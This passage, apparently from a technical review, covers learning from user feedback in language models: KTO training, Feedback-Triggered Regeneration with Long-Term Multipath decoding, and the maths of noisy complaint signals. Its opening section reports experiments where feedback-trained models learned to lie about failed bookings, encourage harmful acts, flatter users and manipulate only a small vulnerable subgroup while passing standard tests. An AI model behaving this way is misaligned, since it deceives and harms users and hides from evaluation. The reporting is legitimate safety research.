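2. The simulation scored the conversations, and the researchers labelled especially good ones thumbs-up and especially bad ones thumbs-down.
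3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made the model more likely to produce the approved responses and less likely to produce the others.

KTO suits this kind of data because it needs only a judgment of each response, whereas many other methods need two responses to the same prompt. The researchers used about 128,000 starting prompts across 28 scenarios in four groups.

| Setting | Starting prompts | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
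|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 76,800 | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking with a broken tool | 12,800 | No mention of the failure | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
| Advice on a risky action | 25,600 | A good short-term experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

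Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved appropriately outside the risky-advice setting. The researchers saw similar changes in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did. The model learned to recognise these users from background details in the prompt, encouraged their harmful desires, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

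The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke these problems and call the risky-advice setting unrealistic. Training on feedback from real conversations has had less dramatic effects, at least on ordinary benchmarks. Liu and colleagues applied KTO to praise and complaints from LMSYS, then tested the models on two benchmarks, neither of which measures manipulation. On MT-Bench, a set of fairly simple questions, Vicuna-7B stayed at 6.09 out of 10 and Mistral-7B rose from 3.09 to 3.88. On the harder WildBench, Vicuna-7B fell from 26.0 to 21.3 and Mistral-7B barely changed.

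### What averaging and filtering can remove

Developers don't have to trust every thumb. They can average the feedback of many users and filter out conversations that look unsuitable for training. To see what averaging does, let q be the quality of an answer, b the amount by which users as a group overrate it, and eᵢ the individual quirk of user i. If user i's rating is q + b + eᵢ, the average over n users is

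q + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

If the quirks are independent and average to zero across the population, the last term shrinks as n grows. A few people who wanted a vegan recipe will then have little effect on the average. One buyer who forgot the discount will also have little effect if most buyers did the sum correctly.

Collecting more responses does not reduce the shared bias b. No traveller can see that the booking failed, so a million ratings would only show more reliably that travellers like the false confirmation. Averaging can also hide harm to a minority. If a model manipulates 2% of users and those users approve, the manipulation won't show up in the average rating.

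Filtering can remove some of the misleading feedback that remains after averaging. A model can separate out personal requests, as Gemini-3-Flash did for Don-Yehiya and colleagues, and it can reject conversations in which a user praises openly dangerous advice. Williams and colleagues tried four filters based on GPT-4o-mini, which often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none worked best in every setting. They also added safety examples to the training data. These improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data.

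In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. For example, it might ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather. A false confirmation contradicts the tool's error message, so a filter with access to that message can check for it. The weather question is harder to filter because it doesn't contradict anything and a helpful assistant could just as easily have asked it.

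## Regenerating from the original prompt after negative feedback

A user's complaint can also be useful within the same conversation. In September 2025, Li and colleagues, mostly at Tencent and Tsinghua University, proposed Feedback-Triggered Regeneration (FTR), in which the model answers the question again from scratch when the user gives negative feedback.

### The procedure

FTR works as follows:

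1. The model answers the user's prompt in the usual way.
2. If the user gives no negative feedback, the answer stands and nothing more happens.
3. If the user gives negative feedback, the model answers the original prompt again, using a more thorough search for a good answer. It receives neither its first answer nor the complaint.

Because the complaint is only a trigger, a thumbs-down works just as well as a written objection.

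Chat users can already trigger a similar regeneration by hand. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for interface designers, describes a regenerate button that replays exactly the same input. In a long conversation, that input includes the turns before the rejected answer. If the user types "try again" instead, the model revises the rejected answer. FTR in effect automates the button's function when a user shows dissatisfaction.

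### Why leave out the answer and the complaint?

Li and colleagues argue that models judge their own answers poorly, so FTR relies on the user's judgement instead. Newer models have the same weakness to a small degree. When Tao and colleagues had two OpenAI models revise their own answers, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2.

They also argue that a correction prompt can mislead the model by pulling it away from reasoning that would have led to the right answer. Even a model that has correctly been told of an error often fails to fix it. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. It seemed to treat the feedback as an instruction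 to change the answer. The abandoned correct answers wouldn't matter if users complained only about wrong ones, but the low repair rate still would. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, telling small models that they were wrong and asking again raised accuracy by only 2.45% on average.

### Long-Term Multipath decoding

The more thorough search in step 3 is called Long-Term Multipath (LTM) decoding. Ordinary decoding commits to one token at a time, which can rule out a better answer early. Suppose an answer can begin with token A, at probability 0.55, or token B, at 0.45. If the best continuation of A has a probability of 0.4 and the best continuation of B has 0.9, the two sequences have probabilities of 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 and 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. A greedy decoder would choose A and miss the more probable sequence.

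LTM avoids this by working on several partial answers at once. For each new token, it does the following:

1. It extends every partial answer with every token in the vocabulary and computes the probability of each resulting sequence, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.
2. It ranks the sequences from most to least probable and keeps them, starting from the top, until their combined probability reaches a fixed share p* of the total.
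3. If more than k* sequences remain, it keeps only the k* most probable.

If P(sⱼ) is the probability of the j-th sequence in the ranking, step 2 keeps the smallest number k for which

P(s₁) + … + P(sₖ) ≥ p* × Σⱼ P(sⱼ)

where the sum on the right covers all the candidates. For Llama3-1B on school maths problems, Li and colleagues set p* to 0.8 and k* to 7. With those settings, if the candidates for the first token had probabilities of 0.42, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, LTM would keep three, which together have 0.82. If one candidate had 0.95, LTM would keep only that one. With a flatter spread of 0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.15, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.07, it would keep five.

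When the answers are complete, LTM returns the one with the lowest perplexity. For an answer of m tokens with probability P, perplexity is

PPL = P^(−1/m)

A low perplexity means that the model gave the answer's tokens high probabilities on average. Perplexity adjusts for length, since every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. A 10-token answer with a probability of 0.10 has a perplexity of 1.26, while a 20-token answer with a probability of 0.05 has a perplexity of 1.16, so LTM would choose the longer answer.

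Beam search, a much older method, also extends several partial answers in parallel, but it keeps the same number at every step. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with an arithmetic problem. At one step, several tokens were about equally likely, and a beam search limited to three sequences dropped those that led to the right answer. LTM kept them by widening to five sequences.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on single answers, without feedback, using six models and three sets of problems. They adjusted the settings so that both methods generated similar numbers of tokens. LTM did better in 15 of the 18 combinations and tied in the other three, but its lead never exceeded 3.3 percentage points and in some cases was a single problem.

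The pruning rule wasn't new either. In *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, Shaham and Levy (2021) tested essentially the same rule, which they called dynamic beam search, on translation and summarisation, and it performed no better than ordinary beam search. Dropping improbable candidates did no harm, but widening the search tended to lower quality, even at steps where many tokens were plausible. Reasoning problems may benefit more from a wider search than translation does, because one wrong token in a calculation can spoil everything after it.

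Perplexity measures the model's confidence, which can be misplaced. If the model nearly always takes "20% off" to mean £20 off, the misreading will probably have the lowest perplexity, and LTM will choose it again.

### Results with simulated feedback

Li and colleagues tested FTR on six open models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models answered 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, 180 simpler ones from MultiArith and 164 programming tasks from HumanEval.

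The experiments used simulated user feedback. In Protocol 1, the feedback came from ground-truth labels, so the system regenerated every wrong answer and kept every correct one. In Protocol 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers and sometimes made mistakes. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems that each model got right. The last column shows how many of the wrong first answers FTR corrected, calculated from the Protocol 1 results.

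| Model | First answers | After FTR, Protocol 1 | After FTR, Protocol 2 | Wrong answers corrected, Protocol 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 20.6% | 36.0% | 26.9% | 19% |
| Llama2-13B | 30.3% | 46.3% | 41.9% | 23% |
| Llama3-1B | 24.5% | 39.9% | 31.0% | 20% |
| Llama3-3B | 77.4% | 87.5% | 83.7% | 45% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 42.2% | 59.4% | 45.9% | 30% |
| Qwen-3B | 83.7% | 90.2% | 87.9% | 40% |

Accuracy rose for every model, partly because Protocol 1 has a perfect trigger. Even so, most wrong answers stayed wrong. Llama3-3B solved 77% of the problems on its first attempt, but when it retried the ones it had failed, it solved only 45% of them, despite the wider search. A lower rate is to be expected if first attempts fail mostly on questions that are hard for the model.

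Under Protocol 2, FTR also beat two self-critique prompts in all 18 combinations of model and problem set. But the self-critique methods used ordinary sampling for their second answers while FTR used LTM, so this result can't show how much hiding the first answer helped.

### A bare trigger compared with a prompt

A model often succeeds on a second attempt even without feedback, so any test of feedback needs a comparison with simply asking again. Many experiments lack one. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for flaws in 1,920 solutions, and retrying the flagged ones with the panel's detailed comments in view raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.5%. The experiment included no blind retries, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the comments. Verma found that when a small code model retried with the failed program and its test results in view, its success rate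 was 12.2 points higher than with no retry, but 6.1 points lower than when it retried from the original prompt.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared two ways of getting another answer whenever the first was wrong according to the ground-truth label. In one, they told the model, "The answer you provided contains factual errors", and asked it to review the question and answer again. In the other, they sent the original prompt again with no comment. Both used the same ordinary sampling. The table gives the results for GSM8K, with the Protocol 1 results for LTM repeated in the last column.

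| Model | Told that the answer was wrong | Original prompt, ordinary sampling | Original prompt, LTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 24.3% | 32.8% | 36.0% |
| Llama2-13B | 35.9% | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama3-1B | 30.1% | 37.4% | 39.9% |
| Llama3-3B | 82.2% | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.2% | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-3B | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.2% |

The bare trigger did better in all 18 combinations. Its lead ranged from one problem, for Llama2-7B on HumanEval, to 15 points, for Qwen-1.5B on MultiArith. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for leaving out the first answer and the complaint, because both methods used the same sampling method and had equally accurate feedback.

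The table also shows that LTM contributed little on GSM8K. Llama3-3B gained 8.5 points from ordinary regeneration and only 1.6 more from LTM. Qwen-1.5B did worse with LTM than with ordinary sampling on both GSM8K and MultiArith, where it scored 83.9% compared with 90.0%. This may be because LTM looks for the answer the model is most confident in, which may well be wrong on a question the model has just failed. A random sample is more likely to give a different answer. On HumanEval, however, LTM raised Qwen-1.5B's score from 51.2% to 73.2%.

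### How an earlier answer gets in the way

Unlike the bare trigger, the prompt in this comparison included the model's first answer and a statement that this answer was wrong. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested these two additions separately. They gave models a maths problem alone, with a wrong draft solution, or with a wrong draft and repeated warnings that its answer was incorrect. When they included a draft, they told the model to check it step by step before writing its own solution. The drafts came from three of the best open models, so a model was often given another model's mistake.

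The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that the open models solved only some of the time.

| Model | Problem alone | With a wrong draft | With a wrong draft marked as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% |

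The draft caused most of the drop in performance. Warning the models about it reversed part of the drop for three of them but made GPT-OSS-120B worse. No model did as well as it had when given only the problem.

Cheng and colleagues tested what the models took from the drafts by using a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four given numbers. A solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. After reading a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions closer to it than their fresh attempts were, even when the draft had been identified as wrong. A model given the five steps for the price of the pens might similarly reject £49.60 but keep the plan that produced it.

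Wrong drafts helped in one case, MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. Five of the six models did better with a draft marked as wrong than without one, and Nemotron-32B's score rose from 67.2% to 80.3%. Ruling out one of four options probably helped, although the same models did worse with a marked draft on GPQA, a harder multiple-choice science test.

Verma found the same effect in small models that write code. The models attempted 378 short Python tasks and could retry a failed task up to eight times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually solved 74.9% of the tasks when every retry started from the original prompt, and 68.8% when it also received its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect. The figures were 77.8% and 70.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 82.0% and 80.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose difference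 could be due to chance.

When the prompt included the model's own failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it didn't. Verma calls this anchoring. Adding programs that solved other tasks made no measurable difference, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the effect. Anchoring most hurt the models that were initially worst at the tasks. This may be because a better model's failed program is usually closer to working, so editing it is more useful.

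*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar problem in small models that use software tools. After a model received an error message for a faulty command, it repeated the command exactly in 19% of cases. Before the failure, it would have written that command in none of them. Most of the effect came from having the command in the transcript.

### Larger models

Li and colleagues tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters, and they note that prompts asking a model to correct itself have worked better in larger models, which follow instructions more reliably. They also warn that LTM tends to produce repetitive text. Repetition matters little in a short calculation, but it could make an essay much worse.

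Stronger models seem less easily misled by a wrong draft. In Cheng and colleagues' test, an unmarked wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91.1% to 84.8%, but Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.4%.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test of a bare trigger on larger models. Each model had five attempts at a task. In one condition, every attempt started from the original prompt, and in another, the model also received all its earlier attempts and a notice that each had failed. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed, so the first condition resembles FTR with ordinary sampling and a user who complains about every wrong answer and no right ones. The table shows the share of tasks solved on two sets of programming problems, averaged over three runs.

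| Model | MBPP Pro, original prompt only | MBPP Pro, with failed attempts | HumanEval Pro, original prompt only | HumanEval Pro, with failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 35.8% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The result for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was the opposite of Li and colleagues'. The model did far better when it could see its failed programs, even though the notice contained no details of the failure. Yen and colleagues suggest that it could work out for itself why the code had failed. Seeing a failed program can also help a model that keeps misreading the task, because the model can then try another interpretation.

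In the coding experiments, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of its previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also the only models that clearly gained from being shown their failed attempts.

Sonnet's advantage may not extend beyond code. Yen and colleagues also used tasks that required specialist knowledge, with a list of requirements for each answer. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, met 36.5% of the requirements they had first failed when they started afresh, and 34.4% when they received their earlier answers and a notice of failure. This difference could easily be due to chance. A model can often find a bug by rereading its program, but it may not notice that an answer fails to meet a requirement it was never given.

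The feedback in these tests was only a notice of failure, which is about the least informative kind possible. A real user may write something useful, which FTR would discard. If someone rejects a pasta recipe because they wanted a vegan one, regenerating from the original prompt will probably produce another recipe with cheese. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments with complaints from real conversations, the open model GPT-OSS scored 54.7% when it revised answers with the user's feedback and 48.5% without it. Hiding the complaint makes most sense when the user has said only that the answer is wrong or has just pressed a feedback button.

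### Time costs

A self-critique method that reviews every answer needs two passes through the model for each question. If there are N questions and one pass takes an average time t, the total is 2·N·t. FTR makes a second pass only after negative feedback, but LTM makes that pass more expensive. Li and colleagues give its total time as

N·t·(1 + p·n)

where p is the share of answers that the model regenerates (unrelated to the threshold p*) and n is the average number of partial answers that LTM keeps. FTR is faster than self-critique when p·n is below 1. With three partial answers, that means regenerating fewer than a third of the answers.

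Processing the partial answers in parallel saves time. Li and colleagues found that an LTM pass with an average of three partial answers then took 1.85 times as long as an ordinary pass, so FTR was faster if it regenerated fewer than about 54% of the answers. Llama3-3B got 22.6% of the GSM8K problems wrong, for a total of 1 + 0.226 × 1.85 = 1.42 passes per question, which matches the measured time.

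FTR was slower than self-critique in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and problem set. Compared with a single pass, FTR was slowest with Llama2-7B on HumanEval, where about 90% of the first answers were wrong and it took 3.87 times as long. It was fastest with Qwen-3B on MultiArith, where almost every first answer was right and it took 1.02 times as long.

Regenerating with ordinary sampling takes less computation. The formula's n is then 1, so the total can't exceed two passes per question even if every answer is wrong. For Llama2-7B on HumanEval, it would take about 1.9 passes instead of 3.87, and the model would solve 14.6% of the tasks instead of 16.5%. Starting from the original prompt can also be faster than showing the model its mistakes. In Verma's experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated about 63,000 tokens when starting afresh and 90,000 when shown its failed programs,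 partly because fresh attempts succeeded after fewer retries.

These figures include only computing time. Self-critique can finish before the user has read anything, but with FTR the user has to read the first answer, notice that something is wrong and complain before the second attempt begins.

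## How the accuracy of the signal limits the gain

Most tests of regeneration described so far used a perfect signal, but real users raise false alarms and miss some errors. A short formula shows how much each kind of mistake reduces the gain.

### Accuracy after one second attempt

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Users complain about 5% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and the system answers those questions again. The new answer is right 90% of the time if the first one was right and 40% of the time if it was wrong.

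| First answer | Number | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no complaint | 760 | 760 |
| Right, complaint | 40 | 36 |
| Wrong, complaint | 120 | 48 |
| Wrong, no complaint | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 844 |

In general, let a be the initial accuracy, f the share of correct answers that draw a complaint, and s the share of wrong answers that do. Let k and r be the chances that the new answer is right after a complaint about a correct answer and a wrong answer respectively. The final accuracy is

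a′ = a(1 − f(1 − k)) + (1 − a)·s·r

The first term counts the correct answers that survive and the second counts the wrong answers that the system corrects. Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy:

a′ − a = (1 − a)·s·r − a·f·(1 − k)

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use the same equation for a model that revises an answer when its own confidence is low. Lee's rule for challenging every answer is the special case in which f and s are both 1. (Lee's k was the share of right answers that the model abandons, which is 1 − k here.)

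A miss leaves a wrong answer unrevised, while a false alarm triggers revision of a correct answer, which may make it wrong. In the example, 880 answers would have been correct with a perfect signal. Misses reduced that number by 32 and false alarms by 4.

In a real service, f and s depend on the software as well as the users. If users complain about half of the wrong answers and the software detects 58% of those complaints, as GPT-4o-mini did with negative feedback, s is 0.29. Software that misclassifies ordinary messages as complaints also raises f.

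### Perfect triggers and fair comparisons

With a perfect trigger, f is 0 and s is 1, so the formula becomes

a′ = a + (1 − a)·r

This can never be lower than a, however bad the second attempts are, so it can hide a large drop in accuracy. In an experiment by Reitich (2026), reported in *Correction and Corruption*, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading worked solutions by Mistral, another open model. The second attempt corrected 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. If ground-truth labels had limited the second attempt to the wrong answers, the model would have kept all 419 right answers and added 32, for an accuracy of 90.2%, which would have made a harmful procedure look useful.

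A test with a ground-truth trigger therefore measures r but not k. For example, when Huang and colleagues used labels to decide which of GPT-4's answers to revise, the score rose from 191 to 195 out of 200. Reitich notes that revision must therefore have corrected exactly four answers and spoiled none.

The same issue affects Protocol 1 in Li and colleagues' tests of Feedback-Triggered Regeneration (FTR). FTR retried only the answers that the labels marked as wrong, while the self-critique prompts revised every answer. With Llama3-3B on GSM8K, FTR scored 87.5%, and a self-critique prompt telling the model to find problems with its answer scored 48.5%. If that prompt had also been used only on the answers marked as wrong, it could not have scored below 77.4%, the accuracy of the first answers. Under Protocol 2, where GPT-4o chose which answers to retry for every method, the same prompt scored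 75.3%.

Ordinary resampling under the same trigger is a fair baseline. The table compares three kinds of second attempt, all with ground-truth labels. The last column is the increase in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong (22.6%).

| Second attempt by Llama3-3B | Final accuracy | Wrong answers corrected (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the answer was wrong | 82.2% | 21% |
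| Original prompt, ordinary sampling | 85.9% | 38% |
| Original prompt, LTM (the wider search used in FTR) | 87.5% | 45% |

FTR beats self-critique by 39 points but beats this baseline by only 1.6. Comparisons should also give each method the same number of attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repaired programs against fresh samples from the same models and found that repair was not always better at an equal budget, especially when the budget was small.

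Tao and colleagues tested a perfect signal by telling five models whether each of their answers to multiple-choice maths questions was correct, then letting them reconsider. Accuracy was higher than with unaided self-review, by amounts ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 points for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from leaving correct answers alone, since the models kept at least 97% of them. They corrected between 17% and 41% of the wrong ones. Guessing among the three remaining options would correct 33%, so the weaker models did worse than guessing.

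### Llama3-3B with an imperfect trigger

In Protocol 2, the trigger made mistakes. Llama3-3B first answered 1,021 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly and 298 incorrectly. GPT-4o flagged 13.03% of the correct answers, or 133, and passed 15.77% of the wrong ones, or 47. That left 251 wrong answers for the system to retry. If r was the same as in Protocol 1, the system corrected about 112 of them, which would have brought the number of correct answers to 1,133. The observed accuracy of 83.7% corresponds to 1,104, so about 29 of the 133 flagged correct answers must have become wrong, which puts k at about 0.78.

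By this estimate, GPT-4o's misses reduced the number of correct answers by about 21, and its false alarms reduced it by another 29. FTR gained 6.3 points, compared with 10.1 with a perfect trigger.

The calculation depends on the meaning of GPT-4o's "FP" (false positive) rate, which Li and colleagues don't define. The counts for MultiArith suggest that it is the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o passed. Llama3-3B got 7 of the 180 problems wrong, and the FP rate is 28.57%, or 2 of those 7. The "FN" rate is 1.73%, or 3 of the 173 correct answers.

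The estimate of k is less certain because the wrong answers that GPT-4o flagged may have been easier or harder to correct than those it missed. For Llama2-7B, Llama3-1B and Qwen-1.5B, the same calculation gives a k below zero, which is impossible. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o tended to miss the wrong answers that a second attempt would have corrected. If this also happened with Llama3-3B, the system corrected fewer than 112 answers and k was higher than 0.78.

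Because regeneration ignores the first answer, retrying every question would give the accuracy of LTM on its own, 80.4%. Using GPT-4o's verdicts to decide which questions to retry raised this by 3.3 points, and using perfect verdicts raised it by 7.1. Feedback from real users would probably add less than GPT-4o's verdicts, because users often let a bad answer pass without comment, whereas GPT-4o judged every answer and caught 84% of the wrong ones.

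### When false alarms outweigh corrections

Regeneration raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils:

(1 − a)·s·r > a·f·(1 − k)

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, users complain about half of its wrong answers, and the system regenerates every answer that draws a complaint. Regeneration corrects 30% of the wrong answers it is applied to and spoils 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, users complain about 25 of these, and regeneration corrects 7.5 on average. If users also complain about 75 correct answers, regeneration spoils 7.5 of them on average, which cancels the gain. Regeneration therefore helps only if users complain about fewer than about 8% of the 950 correct answers.

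The limit falls quickly as models improve. Reitich points out that the ratio a / (1 − a), which determines how much harm a given rate of spoiled answers does, rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. The table uses the same s, r and k as the example.

| First answers right | Highest tolerable share of correct answers that draw complaints |
|---|---|
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 16.7% |
| 95% | 7.9% |
| 98% | 3.1% |
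| 99% | 1.5% |

In practice, r and k would change too. A stronger model should be more likely to repeat a correct answer, but its remaining errors are likely to be harder to correct.

At each of these limits, exactly one complaint in four is justified. If π is the share of complaints that concern wrong answers, the condition can also be written as

π > (1 − k) / (1 − k + r)

This version is easier to check because a developer can estimate π by reviewing a sample of complaints, without checking the answers that received no complaints.

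*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much starting accuracy matters. Zhang had models revise every answer without any outside signal. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model only 5.4%. Even so, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the larger model's fell by 1.1, because they started at 17.4% and 89.3% respectively.

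Part of that 25.5-point gain may be an artefact of scoring. An answer counts as wrong if the scoring program can't find it in the text, for example because the model reached its length limit before stating it. A second attempt can then score better even if the model's reasoning hasn't improved. Chen and colleagues tested small models on 12 combinations of model and task where answers unreadable to the scoring program were common, and found that changes in whether the program could read an answer generally affected accuracy more than changes in the answers themselves. Some published values of r may therefore be too high.

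### What hiding the complaint can protect

When a model can see the user's complaint as it revises an answer, k depends partly on whether the model gives in to the user. Zhang tested five revision instructions on 11 models and found that the instructions that pushed harder for a different answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

Regeneration removes this pressure because the model's input doesn't include the objection. The model may still make a new mistake and replace the correct £57.60 with a wrong total.

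Revision may be especially likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one when the correct answer has drawn a complaint. The GSM8K results imply that LTM would have preserved about 91% of all Llama3-3B's correct answers, but only an estimated 78% of those GPT-4o flagged. GPT-4o may have been more likely to flag answers to problems on which Llama3-3B was unreliable. A system can limit the harm by keeping the first answer available, so that a user who complained by mistake can go back to it.

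### How much the content of criticism adds

The signals discussed so far indicate only that an answer is wrong. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether more detailed criticism helps GPT-4. They used a version from June 2023, so the scores are of historical interest, but few studies separate the parts of a feedback system so clearly.

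The model attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the usual names replaced, so that an action might be called "succumb".

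An ordinary computer program checked each answer and never made a mistake. After a wrong answer, it gave one of three kinds of feedback:

- Binary feedback told the model only that its answer was wrong.
- First-error feedback added the first mistake, such as two connected points with the same colour.
- All-error feedback listed every mistake.

The model then tried again for up to 15 rounds, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in the prompt. In the sampling condition, the researchers repeated the original prompt up to 15 or 25 times, without earlier answers or feedback, until the program accepted an answer. They didn't test all-error feedback for Game of 24 because there is only one error to report.

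| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks and criticises its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Binary feedback | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| First-error feedback | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| All-error feedback | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Sampling, up to 15 answers | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Sampling, up to 25 answers | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
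| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from making several attempts and having a checker that reliably recognised a correct one. Plain sampling matched or came close to the feedback methods on three of the four tasks, and used less compute per attempt because the prompt didn't grow. Without the checker, taking the most common of 15 answers was about as accurate as generating a single answer.

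The self-critique results show that a bad signal can lower accuracy. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, a false-alarm rate of 96%. The self-critique system therefore kept discarding correct answers and often ran out of rounds, which explains why its accuracy fell from 16% to 2%.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback made very little difference. That fits three of the tasks, where the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but not Blocksworld, where pointing out the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% for 25 samples. An error message such as "this action is impossible because the block isn't clear" shows where a plan fails and what is missing. In graph colouring, by contrast, changing one point to fix a clash can create another clash elsewhere.

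An earlier Blocksworld test by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, gave similar but less clear evidence. Binary feedback led to 37 correct plans out of 50, and each of the two kinds of detailed feedback led to 43.

Verma found no detectable benefit from giving small code models detailed feedback. Adding test results to a notice of failure raised the success rate by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points for the three model sizes. The comparison between sampling and binary feedback may apply less to newer models, since Sonnet 4.6 did much better on programming tasks when it could see its failed attempts.

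### Repeated complaints

A user who is still dissatisfied after the second answer can complain again. If the user recognises every wrong answer, as the checking programs did, each further attempt can only help. If the user accepts some wrong answers, further attempts run into a limit, for which Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula. Let p be the chance that any one attempt at a question is right, and suppose that attempts are independent and the user stops at the first answer that draws no complaint. With unlimited attempts, the chance of ending with a right answer is

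p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s))

This is the share of accepted answers that are right. If p = 0.3, f = 0.05 and s = 0.5, it is 45%. The user's complaints raise the chance of success from 30% to 45%, but allowing more attempts can't raise it further, because the user may accept a wrong answer on each new attempt.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a limit in programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed a short set of tests, then used a longer set to find faulty programs among those accepted. Weaker models produced more of these faulty programs, and many of the models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized accepted faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

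Even a perfect signal can't help much with questions that the model almost never gets right. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solved competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. The measured solve rates imply that ten attempts would include a right answer 61% of the time. That figure would have been 96% if every problem had been equally hard, but the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

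The first few retries usually help the most. In Verma's experiment, about half of the improvement from eight retries came in the first two.

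## What feedback of different detail says about where the error lies

A bare "that's wrong" doesn't make any step more suspect relative to the others, but a complaint about a particular calculation can. We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to calculate how much difference this makes.

### The limit on a bare complaint

Suppose the answer is wrong. Let P(i) be the chance, before any complaint, that the first error is at step i, and let cᵢ be the chance that the user complains if it is. After a complaint, the chance that the error is at step i is

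P(i | complaint) = P(i)·cᵢ / Σⱼ P(j)·cⱼ

where the sum runs over all the steps. If users are equally likely to complain wherever the error is, every cᵢ is the same number and cancels out. Five steps that each had a 0.2 chance of containing the error still have a 0.2 chance each.

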